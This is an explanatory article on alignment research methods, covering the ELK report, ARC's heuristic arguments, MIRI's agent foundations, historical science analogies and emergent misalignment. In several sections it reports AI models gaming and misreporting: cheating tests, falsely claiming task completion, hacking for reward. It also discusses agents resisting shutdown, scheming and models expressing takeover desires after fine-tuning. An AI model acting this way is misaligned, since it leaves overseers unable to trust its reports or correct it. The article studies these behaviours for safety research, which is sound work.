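# Theory, experiment and delegation in AI alignment research

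## What alignment research tries to do, and why its methods are disputed

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Researchers disagree about how to work on it. Some use argument and proof to try to establish how to build a very capable system safely, while others train existing systems, test them and examine their inner workings. Researchers also disagree about who should do the work. One prominent plan is to hand most of it to AI systems, while some people would rather pay outsiders to solve the hard part.

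### Aligning what?

"Alignment" has several conflicting definitions. A common one, given in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), is the process of making an AI's goals, values and behaviours consistent with what its creators or operators intend. But scientists still cannot say what goals or values today's systems have, or whether they have coherent ones. Most current research therefore deals only with behaviour, and in practice alignment means "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

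A model can behave well without having good goals. In a long argument in the comments on Nguyen and Barnett's *PSA* (2026), a short post on the forum LessWrong about who works on alignment, one commenter gave the example of a model that has an urge to make paperclips but never acts on it. That model can satisfy someone who asks only that it follow its specification, but not someone who asks that it have good values.

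*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) instead traces much of the confusion to people often having different objects in mind when they use the word, even before they disagree about what properties the object should have. On the paper's thinnest conception, an AI is aligned if it does what we want it to do, and aligning it means making it better at carrying out tasks. Little then separates alignment research from ordinary product improvement. Some researchers would rather reserve the word for systems far beyond today's. Another commenter on *PSA* disagreed, holding that it is natural to ask whether a weaker system is aligned and that the answer matters for the risks of AI.

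The standard technique for aligning current models has been reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they approve of. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, acknowledged that this worked pretty well for models at the time, but made the common argument that it would later fail because humans will not be able to supervise superhuman models reliably.

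Superintelligence, the later case, is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one. In *AI #195*, a November 2026 issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but might not. People still disagree about the definition of superintelligence and the size of the danger, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, though they argue that the danger is serious.

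The phrase "aligning superintelligence" is ambiguous. A commenter on *PSA* asked whether Nguyen and Barnett meant methods that work at any level of capability, or methods that work on the earliest superintelligent systems and give those systems enough time to work out how to align their successors. The commenter thought the second might be much easier, and plausibly sufficient.

### Who does the work

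Several groups recur in these disputes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, did much of the early theoretical work and now mainly warns the public and politicians against building superintelligence. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays an account of a 2026 meeting in Washington where MIRI's president, Nate Soares, took anxious questions from about six lawmakers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a smaller nonprofit that leans towards theory, looks for explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does. Its research programme comes from Paul Christiano, who co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback and by November 2026 also sat on the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to the careers charity 80,000 Hours (2026).

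The safety teams at AI companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mostly run experiments, and they have access to large models that outsiders often lack. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body whose Alignment Team ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million research funding programme. Bowkis and Buhl work at the institute.

Resolution is a nonprofit that researchers from that team launched in June 2026, originally under the name Sequent, with Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment. Its founders complained that "alignment is not on track", which Clark (2026) put in the headline of *Import AI 461*. They intend to combine theory with experiment and automate as much of both as they can. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has since granted them $160 million, as they reported in *Announcing our $160M grant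 from Coefficient Giving*.

### Theory and experiment

Theoretical research is work that other researchers judge mainly by argument, definition and proof. In debate, for example, two AI systems are trained by arguing against each other in front of a weaker judge. A theorist might try to prove that, with enough training time and data, this scheme reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level. Resolution calls such a result an asymptotic guarantee. These guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms, but nobody has one for neural networks, which all the leading AI models use. Resolution's founders do not expect to prove one either. They plan to make certain assumptions about the training process, prove the guarantee from those, and then make real training match the assumptions as closely as possible.

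A competent mathematician can check whether the conclusion of such a proof follows from its assumptions, but the proof cannot establish whether those assumptions resemble the training of a real model. Much theoretical work has no formal proofs, and researchers call this work "conceptual". An example is asking whether a system that passes every test might still have reasons to behave differently once the tests stop. Joe Carlsmith, in the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), distinguishes conceptual research from work that people can check by experiment or by formal methods. He says the only check on conceptual research is that "humans think about it", which he considers a weak check.

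Experimental, or empirical, research is work that researchers judge mainly by training, testing or inspecting real models. For example, a tester can give a model an impossible programming task. Programming tasks usually come with automatic tests, so the model can either report failure or try to cheat the tests. Bowkis and colleagues collect two results of this kind from the companies' own 2026 documents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. The two figures measure different behaviours, so they can't be used to rank the models. Anyone with access to the models and tasks can rerun the tests to check the numbers. What the results imply about a far more capable model is a matter of judgement, as is whether a theorist's assumptions are realistic.

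Many projects belong to both camps. In an ordinary science, researchers build a theory to explain experiments, derive a prediction from it and test the prediction with more experiments. Resolution calls for alignment research to work the same way. The labels are most useful for asking whether a sceptical colleague would be persuaded by a gap in the proof or by a result that came out wrong.

### Three uses of "direct"

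Arguments about priorities often turn on the phrase "direct technical work", meaning research on the alignment problem itself. People use it in at least three ways:

1. running experiments on models, as opposed to reasoning about them;
2. working on the alignment of superintelligence itself, as opposed to nearby problems such as the behaviour of current products;
3. doing research, as opposed to supporting it through policy, funding or recruitment.

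An engineer who trains a current model to admit its mistakes works directly with models. A mathematician who proves a theorem about debate between superhuman systems may never touch a model, but still works directly on superintelligence. Both do research, unlike the official who drafts safety rules or the foundation officer who funds the mathematician.

The dispute under *PSA* shows how easily these are confused. The post was first titled *PSA: Almost nobody is working on alignment*. Nguyen and Barnett later called that title unnecessarily provocative, and the post now says that almost nobody is "directly working on superintelligent alignment", which is a very different claim. They then list the work they regard as indirect: capability evaluations (tests of what a model is able to do), risk assessments, policy, attempts to understand misalignment, and control, which means keeping a system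 from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Policy is on the list because it is not technical research, whereas the study of misalignment in present models is technical and can count as indirect only because it does not address superintelligence directly. Nguyen and Barnett concede that this study perhaps deserves partial credit, and that they have no strong view on where to draw the line.

Several commenters defined alignment work differently. One used "direct alignment work" for research on honesty, on how training generalises and on the inner workings of networks, all of which can be done on existing models. Another complained that any contact with current frontier models seemed to disqualify a person from doing alignment. The usage they objected to is almost the reverse of the one that treats experiments as direct work and theory as indirect. The dispute over how many people work on alignment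 depends heavily on which definition is used.

### Feedback loops, and a test that nobody can safely run

A feedback loop is the process by which researchers learn from evidence that an idea was wrong. People who try to make AI more capable have a fast one. They train a model, score it on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), change the training and repeat.

Other sciences have taken longer to correct their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. Physicists widely accepted it despite the lack of evidence, and gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The correction took decades, but nobody was hurt in the meantime. This sort of self-correction works less well where hypotheses are hard to verify,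 as in much of psychology.

Alignment research on present models has a kind of feedback loop, in which a company releases a model, users catch it misbehaving, and the company retrains it. Superintelligence, the system of most concern, does not exist yet, so nobody can observe and correct it in this way. Once it does exist, the most informative observation would be whether it takes harmful actions when it has a real chance to do serious harm, but a failed test could be a catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that researchers must study stand-ins instead. These include tests of a model's honesty, readings of its internal activity, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned in order to examine them. Researchers must then judge how well results from these stand-ins apply to superintelligence. Singh also notes in *What are AI neolabs and why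 are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that testing can reveal failures but cannot prove that every significant safety problem is gone.

People on both sides of the argument about method accept this difficulty. A commenter on *PSA* who preferred theory admitted that theory without experimental tests is really hard and has a poor historical record, but objected that experiments on superintelligence require somebody to build it first. A reply gave the experimenters' usual answer, that people can delay superintelligence only for a limited time and that lessons from weaker systems may carry over. Resolution's founders want reasons for confidence before anyone trains such a system, especially reasons to think that good behaviour in situations researchers control will continue outside them.

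### Which work comes first, and who can do it?

This dispute raises two questions. The first is whether theory or experiment should take priority when experienced researchers are scarce and superintelligence may be close. The second is whether those researchers can delegate the work to others.

Delegation here means giving a research problem to another person or an AI system and relying on the result. It comes in degrees. A laboratory may let AI agents write code and run experiments while its own staff choose the questions and interpret the answers. With more delegation, agents might also propose the research directions, and humans would review the results roughly as a funding body reviews the work it has funded. The most extreme case is what Carlsmith calls "hand-off", where humans no longer play any meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good. Delegation to people also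 varies, from hiring an assistant for a defined job to offering money to whoever solves the problem.

Anyone who delegates a task has to evaluate the result. This is fairly easy when there is an agreed criterion of success, as with a proof, and much harder when the task is to judge whether a body of evidence shows a system to be safe. Carlsmith points out that human experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Those experts could at least have done some of the research themselves. A funder with no training in the field could not, and the experts would be in the same position if an AI system gave them an argument beyond their own abilities. The difficulty of judging research one could not have done also bears on the choice between theory and experiment, since the evaluator has different things to check in a proof and in an experimental result.

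## How theoretical alignment research works, and the case for putting it first

The case for putting theory first starts from the premise that nobody can safely test a superintelligent system. Its proponents think experiments on weaker systems can provide only some of the grounds for trusting a superintelligent one, and that the rest has to come from working the problem out beforehand.

### The argument from untestability

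The best-known version of this argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means an AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. Yudkowsky thinks people would solve alignment in about a hundred years if they could retry as often as they liked, as scientists usually can. But he expects a misaligned system above a certain level of capability to kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again.

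Developers can't train a model by scoring actions that would kill the people scoring them, so they have to train it where it can't do serious harm and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to situations where it can.

Yudkowsky doubts that alignment methods that work on weak models will carry over to more capable ones, partly because some problems appear only in capable systems. For example, a very weak model can't plan to look well behaved to deceive its programmers. He reasons that if this problem is about average in how early it appears, roughly half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will appear even later. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early on purpose, but to rely on this, they would have to foresee every dangerous problem, recreate it realistically, and find a fix that still works in a far more capable system.

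Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet once they became clever enough, people invented contraception. He calls human evolution the one data point we have of an optimising process producing general intelligence. That makes it relevant, but it is only one case, and natural selection differs from a team of engineers in many ways.

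Some of the behaviour he feared has since appeared in systems weak enough to study. Paul Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that AI systems already know when someone is evaluating them, and that one model tried to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get reward. These examples are some evidence against the idea that the worst problems will stay hidden until it is too late. Christiano is less reassured, because he thinks going from that hack to an attempt to take over the US government would take only a smarter model, not anything conceptually new. He also wouldn't bet that the failure of current methods will show researchers how to fix them.

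Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that experiments might not be enough, not that theory would be. Yudkowsky himself thinks the problems are currently beyond the field's reach.

### Plans that miss the hard part

In July 2022 Nate Soares applied similar reasoning to the whole field, in a post about how various plans "miss the hard bits" of alignment. It builds on his previous post, *A central AI alignment problem*, where he argued that working out how to aim an AI at anything is harder than deciding where to aim it. He expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains but its good behaviour does not. He asks what each research plan would do about that.

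One plan is to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. In response, Soares considers a simpler goal, building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is carbon atoms in a particular arrangement, so it is much easier to define than truth. Yet he thinks nobody knows how to make a system keep pursuing even that goal after the turn. The truthfulness plan therefore assumes a solution to the problem it was supposed to solve. He is more favorable to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, but thinks its researchers are not ambitious enough. Their tools would have to keep working on a mind that had just acquired concepts of its own.

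Soares wrote most of these exchanges as dialogues with imaginary versions of real researchers, and warned that he was probably misunderstanding their proposals. One imaginary researcher, a composite of the safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, makes the good objection that natural selection involved no deliberate effort to make humans care about leaving descendants, so a little such effort by developers might be enough to do better. Soares answers that all the clever ideas he has considered look likely to fail.

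This disagreement is hard to settle because Soares does not expect much more evidence before the turn arrives. Well-behaved models do not count against his view, since he predicts that models will behave well until then. A sceptic could fairly object that this keeps the prediction from being tested, and Soares could correctly reply that this doesn't make it false. They would have to keep arguing from their general views of how intelligence works.

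### A vault, a diamond and two reporters

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, usually called the ELK report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) tried to do theory in a way that makes mistakes easier to find. The report is ARC's best-known work and shows the method in full.

In one thought experiment, a building protects a diamond with a camera and complicated machinery. The owner can watch the camera feed but doesn't know how to work the machinery, so an AI operates it. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would like best.

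A video can show the diamond in place either because it is safe or because a thief has taken it and rigged the camera to show a fake. The owner can't follow the actions and can't tell the two videos apart. But if the camera is rigged, the predictor must somehow have taken that into account to predict the picture correctly. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, and the problem is to get the AI to report it.

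The obvious approach is to add a "reporter", an extra piece of network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train it on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest on hard ones. To see how this could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables whose arrows show which ones depend on which. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

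- The **direct translator** looks up what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms. The predictor might track what is at every point in space, for example, while the human thinks only of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag".
- The **human simulator** looks only at the actions and the video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

Both reporters give the same answers on easy cases, because people are right about them. If the camera shows a convincing fake, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. Training rewards correct answers on the easy cases, so the honest translator scores no higher than the simulator. If the people who label the data make a mistake, the simulator scores higher because it copies the mistake.

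The report then proceeds as a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which the method produces the wrong reporter. The builder can object that the breaker's story is inconsistent. If the story is consistent, the builder has to propose a different method.

The builder might ask a person to operate the vault and try to fool other people. The operator knows which trick they used, so they can label cases that would fool an observer. This exposes a reporter that copies the observer. The breaker then proposes a reporter that reasons like an extremely thorough human, checking for every trick a person could think of. It gets all the operator's cases right, but still misses a trick based on physics that no human understands.

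So the builder lets AI assistants teach people more science. But training a network to predict something may take far fewer resources than explaining it to humans, and Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs few resources beyond those used to train the unsafe system. If the resources run out before people have caught up, the gap between them and the network remains. The builder then suggests using the same kind of search to find the best possible model of the world and give it directly to people. The breaker points out that this model might not contain anything recognisable as a diamond.

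Another approach is to penalise the bad reporter for how it works. Training would then minimise

errors on the training questions + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty matters. Since the two reporters make equally few errors, the one with the smaller penalty wins. A penalty on complexity looks promising, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning and the translator needs only a sort of dictionary. But the model of human reasoning stays the same size however large the predictor grows, while the dictionary may keep getting longer. For a large enough predictor, the penalty favours the simulator.

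The builder can also penalise reporters that rely on the last stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor must compute that the diamond is gone before it can compute what people will see much later, so an honest reporter should be able to answer early. The breaker imagines a careful robber who rigs the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may still steal it. A reporter penalised for using later computation can answer "safe" at that point, which is wrong if the robber goes ahead.

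### Progress without experiments

Nobody trained a network in any of these rounds. Christiano and colleagues count two results as success. One is a method that nobody can break on paper, which would then be ready for experiments. The other is a counterexample that defeats every method they can think of and makes them doubt that the problem has a solution.

The game has rules to keep it from becoming vague. A breaker must show that the model understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong, and that it has the information to do better. Borderline cases don't count. The players can leave details out but must be able to supply them if asked, much as a mathematician can leave steps out of a proof. If they try to make an idea precise and fail, they treat the failure as a mistake to learn from.

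The breaker only has to find a possible world, even an unlikely one, where the method fails. Most engineers would not use such a strict standard. Christiano and colleagues adopt it because a method that works at human level might fail soon afterwards, with no time to invent another. They also think the worst case may be easier to study, since they can use toy examples and try many ideas in the time it would take to implement one.

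A counterexample is often much easier to check than to find. Someone who would never have thought of the careful robber can follow the story and see why it defeats the proposal, so outsiders can check part of the work. They have much less to go on when no counterexample turns up, because the people looking may just not have been clever enough to find one. In that case, Carlsmith's complaint that the only check on conceptual research is people thinking about it applies fully.

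Other theorists can also reject the rules. Soares thought ELK missed the hard part. He compared the reporter to a brain scanner that researchers develop while watching mammals evolve. It might decode an animal's vision quite well, then become useless when one species suddenly invents language and abstract mathematics. A reporter that kept up would itself need to be very capable, and someone would then have to explain why it stayed honest. Soares also objected that a system's new abilities might not come from training, just as most modern human knowledge came from culture rather than genes. Christiano and colleagues had set out to handle anything training could produce, so even their worst case leaves out such abilities.

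In 2021 they hoped to make significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Christiano gave about even odds that a worst-case solution exists. A prize contest brought in more ideas, including rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to that idea, in which the reporter randomises its behaviour. Nobody has yet published a method that withstands the game's counterexamples. EleutherAI, a group that mostly runs experiments, also has a project page on the problem, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which treats it as a question about information in trained models.

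### Heuristic arguments

One suggestion in the ELK report was to tell the two reporters apart by why their answers are consistent. Since then, ARC has mainly studied the reasons for a network's behaviour. It wants to explain that behaviour from the network's own arithmetic, use the explanation to predict what the network will do in new situations, and train models using those predictions.

A complete proof about a large network is probably infeasible, so ARC looks for heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs. A heuristic argument gives a best estimate by assuming that things are unrelated until someone finds a connection. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out this idea.

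A whole number from 901 to 1,100 is prime if none of the eleven primes from 2 to 31 divides it. Half of all numbers are not divisible by 2, two-thirds are not divisible by 3, four-fifths are not divisible by 5, and so on. If these facts are independent, we can multiply:

1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 × … × 30/31 ≈ 0.153.

So about 15.3% of the numbers should be prime. The true figure is 30 out of 200, or 15%, so we got close without checking any of them. But the independence assumption isn't quite right, and for very large numbers the same calculation gives a result about 12% too high. Mathematicians know why and can correct it. Any heuristic argument might need this kind of correction, unlike a valid proof.

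ARC hopes to do the same for neural networks. Christiano describes this as two bets. The first is that every computation has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely. Mathematicians and physicists mostly work on that assumption, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a version of it the "no coincidence principle". The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. Training finds complicated behaviour automatically, so perhaps a similar search could find the explanations. Christiano gives this bet less than even odds.

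The alternative to a heuristic argument is sampling, which means running the model many times and counting how often it fails. Sampling is bad at estimating how often rare events happen. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent trials, a tester can be about 95% confident only that its failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. A model that answers a million requests a day could still fail almost 300 times a day.

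This gives ARC a standard that others can check. The *Heuristic explanations* entry in Shallow Review, an outside survey of safety research, gives the current goal as methods that are provably at least as accurate as sampling. In a 2024 paper, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared several methods of estimating the probability of rare outputs from small language models. The methods that used the model's internals beat simple sampling, but the best one searched for inputs that cause the rare output. An approach closer to ARC's aims, which estimated the probability from patterns in the model's internal activity, did worse.

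According to a summary of Hilton's later talk, *Low probability estimation*, the team then moved to theory about simpler networks with random weights and adopted the bold conjecture that anything that can be estimated by random sampling can be estimated at least as well by analysing the structure. The Alignment Research Center has since reported on its website fairly general methods that compete with sampling on one family of mathematical problems, averages of random products. One of its researchers wrote that the group was making theoretical progress faster in 2025 than at any time since 2022.

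In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano admits that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks, and says that explaining its AlgZoo models, a collection of tiny networks, would be "a huge milestone". One of them, which picks out the second-largest number in a list, has 432 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while the largest language models have trillions. Another commenter claimed to have explained the 432-parameter network exactly, but posted a summary written by an AI model and kept the code private, so other readers could not check the claim.

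Even if its research succeeds, ARC does not expect humans to be able to read its explanations. According to Christiano, its methods would never output a statement like "the model is trying to take over". Someone would instead use them to estimate how likely an investigation is to find that something had gone horribly wrong, and that estimate would rise when the model started trying to take over. Christiano concedes that this fails if the model takes over in a way that no investigation would reveal.

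Another difficulty, raised in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), is that a useful explanation has to account for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, even though scheming adds nothing to a model's measured performance. It must do this without also having to cover everything else that adds nothing. Someone who had returned to ARC commented there that the group had much clearer answers in 2026 than in 2025, though perhaps not more comforting ones. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* liked the ideas but wanted a less ambitious version that tested its assumptions along the way. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of the agenda it had received.

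Christiano puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He thinks the work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, say from 20% to 19.6%. These are personal guesses. He also expects that if the project fails, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, and few theoretical programmes in alignment have come with such a timeframe.

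### MIRI's record

MIRI has the longest record of theoretical alignment work, so people often judge theory by that record. In the mid-2010s its main programme was "agent foundations", an attempt to define concepts such as belief, decision and goals mathematically before anyone built a system so powerful that confusion about them would be fatal.

The off switch is an example of these problems. If an agent gets 10 points for finishing its task and none for being switched off, it will try to stop people from reaching the switch. If it gets 20 points for being off, it will press the switch itself. If both outcomes are worth 10, it has no reason to interfere, but no reason to keep the switch working either. MIRI looked for a formula that avoids all three problems, and Yudkowsky reports that it failed to find one. The programme's successes include logical induction, a method MIRI published in 2016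 for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

Outsiders found this work hard to judge. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, had its technical advisers and several academics review a selection of MIRI's papers. It judged the output to be about what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years, and gave MIRI $500,000. The next year it gave $3.75 million, partly because a leading machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. The reviewers in both years were competent and had read the work, and nobody disputed the proofs. The work was hard to judge because the proofs couldn't show whether the theorems would help to align AI systems.

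MIRI was also pessimistic about its own research. It started a new set of research directions in 2017, and at the end of 2020 it announced that these had largely failed and that its leaders were looking for something better. Outsiders could not learn much from the failure because MIRI had kept most of the work private. In 2022 Soares still thought that a few people connected with MIRI were working on the right problems, but he expected them to need a century at the pace of the previous decade. In 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities, ahead of research, because its leaders no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time.

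Ten years of effort by a small group is weak evidence that the problem has no theoretical solution, but better evidence against relying on one to arrive soon. Soares put the number of people trying this sort of thing at three to six, and wondered what fifty might do. Yudkowsky takes the failures as a sign of how hard the problem is. He also thinks the field can't recognise real progress, so another billion dollars would mostly produce noise. If he is right, anyone who wants to expand theory has a problem, because funders would have no good way to choose what to pay for.

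### Is theory in a slump?

One commenter on *PSA* wrote that theoretical alignment is "in a slump" because it is hard to see how it fits language models. Five years earlier, the commenter said, people assumed that building a general intelligence would require deep insight into intelligence, and hoped the same insight would show how to steer it. Then companies built very capable systems through more computing power, more data and a lot of trial and error. On this view, alignment will advance the same way, through work on narrow questions, such as whether a company can catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning.

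This objection is strong against work that depended on the old assumption, but weaker against ARC. A commenter from ARC replied that many theorists had long expected language models to scale up to general intelligence, and that ARC's methods, if they work, apply directly to such models. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano points to a 2016 post where he guessed that large neural networks with memory and attention, trained by a form of reinforcement learning, could reach human level. The ARC commenter explained the slump differently, saying that incremental work naturally looks more exciting as real problems get closer. But ARC can't yet explain a network with 432 parameters, so the connection between its methods and language models is still mostly a hope.

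An older objection is that theory without tests has a poor record in science. Christiano and colleagues accept much of this. They think it is very difficult to make solid progress without something like experiment or proof, and they suspect that many questions in alignment theory will turn out to be badly posed. Their game was meant to provide such a check. It can show whether a method fails in an imagined world, but not whether that world resembles the real one.

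Defenders of theory also point out that it identified the problem. People were arguing that a capable AI might resist being switched off, or behave well only while someone was watching, long before any system could do either. Without those arguments, there might be few experimenters working on alignment. This is theory's best achievement, but it doesn't show that theory can solve the problem. The arguments that persuaded people were mostly informal and fairly short, and it is hard to name a later piece of mathematics that has made a deployed system safer.

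The best remaining reason to do theory now is that there may be no good time later. Christiano gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If they do, he expects people to gain months or years by slowing down, not decades. Experienced researchers would be busy with emergencies during that time, and AI systems might still produce "slop" when asked for new concepts. An approach worked out in advance would then be very useful.

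This argument supports having a backup plan, but justifying putting theory first would take more. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* expresses just as much concern about supervising superhuman models, yet treats the problem as a machine learning one that researchers can study scientifically as models improve. Christiano himself now thinks he undervalued scientific understanding in 2016. He believes it should make up the large majority of alignment work, with a little effort going to fundamentally new methods like his own.

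## How experimental alignment research works, and the case for putting it first

Christiano thinks scientific understanding should make up most alignment work, and experimenters say something similar about their own field. They think the quickest way to learn how AI systems go wrong is to train some, deliberately make them go wrong and study the results. They mostly accept that nobody can safely run the final test on a superintelligence, but they expect to learn a great deal before that point and doubt that anyone can reason their way to the answer without data.

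### The case for informed trial and error

A long argument can easily be wrong even when each step is probably right. If an argument has ten independent steps, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A valid proof avoids this problem because each step follows with certainty from the ones before, but most arguments about future AI are not proofs. An experiment halfway through lets researchers check the first five steps before they build on them. Without one, people who start from different assumptions can argue for decades, making their arguments more elaborate without learning who is wrong.

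This reasoning was weaker when nobody knew what a dangerous AI would look like. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 news article, leading AI researchers were still debating in 2019 whether anyone could get an AI to understand human values. Systems like AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing millions of games against itself, gave little reason to think this was possible. Language models instead learn from a vast amount of human writing, and pick up a fair understanding of human values from it. If the first superintelligent systems descend from these models, researchers who experiment on current models are at least studying the right kind of system.

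Some researchers go further. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at the safety groups FAR.AI and Redwood Research, quit his job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He told Transformer that he expects current strategies to be enough. In his view, developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. New models need enormous capital and improve slowly during training, so he doesn't expect any one model to gain a decisive advantage.

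That contradicts Yudkowsky's premise that the first serious failure will also be the last. Someone who agrees with Garriga-Alonso has little need for a theory in advance, but someone who accepts Yudkowsky's premise will want to know whether experiments on weak systems have ever prepared people for a first attempt at something dangerous.

### Relativity, reactors and stealth aircraft

In a long debate among commenters on *PSA*, one claimed that every new science since at least the eighteenth century has grown out of trial and error with a narrow understanding of the subject, and that abstract theory usually came much later. Many examples fit this claim. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the theory of heat engines. Nicolas Appert invented canning about fifty years before germ theory explained why it worked.

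General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is the best-known counterexample, but Einstein could still test his theory against data, using only calculation. In 1907 he started from the idea that, in a small enough region, nobody can tell gravity from acceleration. He published his field equations in 1915, and physicists didn't detect the gravitational waves he had predicted until a century later. Astronomers had known since 1859, however, that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 arcseconds a century. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated this shift from an early version of the theory and got 18 arcseconds. The wrong answer became one of his reasons for abandoning that version.

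The early nuclear reactors, or "piles", are a closer comparison with AI because a mistake could have been dangerous. A reactor's behavior depends on its reproduction factor, *k*, the average number of further fissions each fission causes. The chain reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. One commenter said physicists had no developed theory when they built the piles of 1939–1941. Another replied that physicists understood *k* and had invented control rods well before any pile could sustain a reaction.

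Both had a point. The physicists knew what *k* meant but couldn't calculate it from first principles, partly because it depended on trace impurities in their materials. So Enrico Fermi's group built piles too small to sustain a reaction and measured them. The first, in 1941, showed that even an infinitely large pile of the same kind would have a *k* of only about 0.87. With purer materials, the group built a full-sized pile in Chicago in 1942. They added one layer at a time, took measurements as the pile grew, and closely predicted when the reaction would sustain itself.

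Physicists could learn about a large, dangerous pile from small, safe ones because a simple theory connected the two. Alignment researchers also have small, fairly safe systems to experiment on, but they don't know of a quantity like *k* that measures how close a model is to becoming dangerous.

The design of stealth aircraft relied more on theory. In the 1970s, engineers at Lockheed used a Soviet physicist's theory of how edges scatter radio waves to compute a shape that radar would barely detect. A commenter on *PSA* estimated that shape reduces an aircraft's radar signature by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and that absorbent materials reduce it by a factor of about 10. These figures are shaky, since the commenter was recalling an engineer's remark in a memoir and couldn't give the page. Lockheed also tested its design by putting a model on a pole and pointing radar at it, so if the shape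 had been bad, the company would have lost only a model.

The same commenter asked whether each project could still have succeeded if experiments had been extremely expensive. They thought stealth aircraft and atomic bombs would have been possible at 10 to 100 times the cost, but that no realistic budget would have produced either without theory. The claim about theory is persuasive, but it is doubtful that the bomb could have been built without experiments. Another commenter pointed out that its designers needed to know how readily neutrons react with the material, which nobody could work out without measuring it.

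Counting examples won't settle the argument, because the count depends on what people include. For instance, the commenter who made the original claim didn't consider general relativity a major branch of science. In nearly all of these cases, people could also recover from failure. An explosion in Alfred Nobel's laboratory killed five people, and chemists carried on. So history is good evidence that theory rarely gets far without data, but poor evidence that trial and error is enough when one error could kill everyone. Another commenter thought the main benefit of theory is getting something right the first time. For example, someone canning food who has never heard of germs might not think to boil the can.

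### A side effect of insecure code

Experiments can also turn up things nobody thought to look for. The best recent example in alignment is emergent misalignment, where training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in general. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident.

In early 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples contained a request for help with Python code and an answer that had a security hole. None mentioned violence or power. Yet when the researchers asked the model about unrelated subjects, its answers sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a desire to take over the world. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not do this, so the insecure code caused the behavior,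 not fine-tuning in general.

The size of the effect depends on which questions are asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original group got misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions it had picked because they showed interesting behaviour. On the 48 questions it had registered in advance, which give the fairer estimate, the figure was 6%.

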